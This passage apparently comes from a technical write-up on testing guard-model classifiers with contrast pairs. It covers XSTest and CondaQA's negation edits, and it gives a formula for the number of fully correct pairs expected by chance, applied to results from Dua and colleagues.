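The last addition is a set of pairs whose labels should differ. XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, is a starting point, but it may now be too easy, since Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists it as saturated for general language models. Response classifiers would also need pairs of responses rather than prompts. CondaQA, a reading test that Johnson and Marasović analyse, has a better structure. Each original text comes with one paraphrase of a negation, one edit that changes what is negated and one that removes the negation. A test for guard models with this structure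 would cover both stability and over-invariance on the same texts.

More fully correct pairs can simply follow from higher accuracy, so Johnson and Marasović also calculate how many to expect by chance. If a model gets a of 2n texts right and its errors fall at random, the probability that exactly c of the n pairs are fully correct is:

P(c | a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

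C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c pairs from n. The second factor counts the ways to place the remaining correct answers in separate pairs, and the power of 2 counts the ways to choose which text in each of those pairs is correct. The denominator counts all the ways to choose which a texts are correct.

They applied this to an earlier experiment by Dua and colleagues, who trained a question-answering model on whole groups of related questions with contrasting answers. Accuracy rose from 65.7% to 76.6%, and the share of fully correct pairs rose from 52.1% to 64.7%. Both before and after this training, the model had more fully correct pairs than almost any random arrangement of the same number of errors would give. A constant answer or a shifted threshold could not produce that result, because the model had to give different answers to nearly identical questions.
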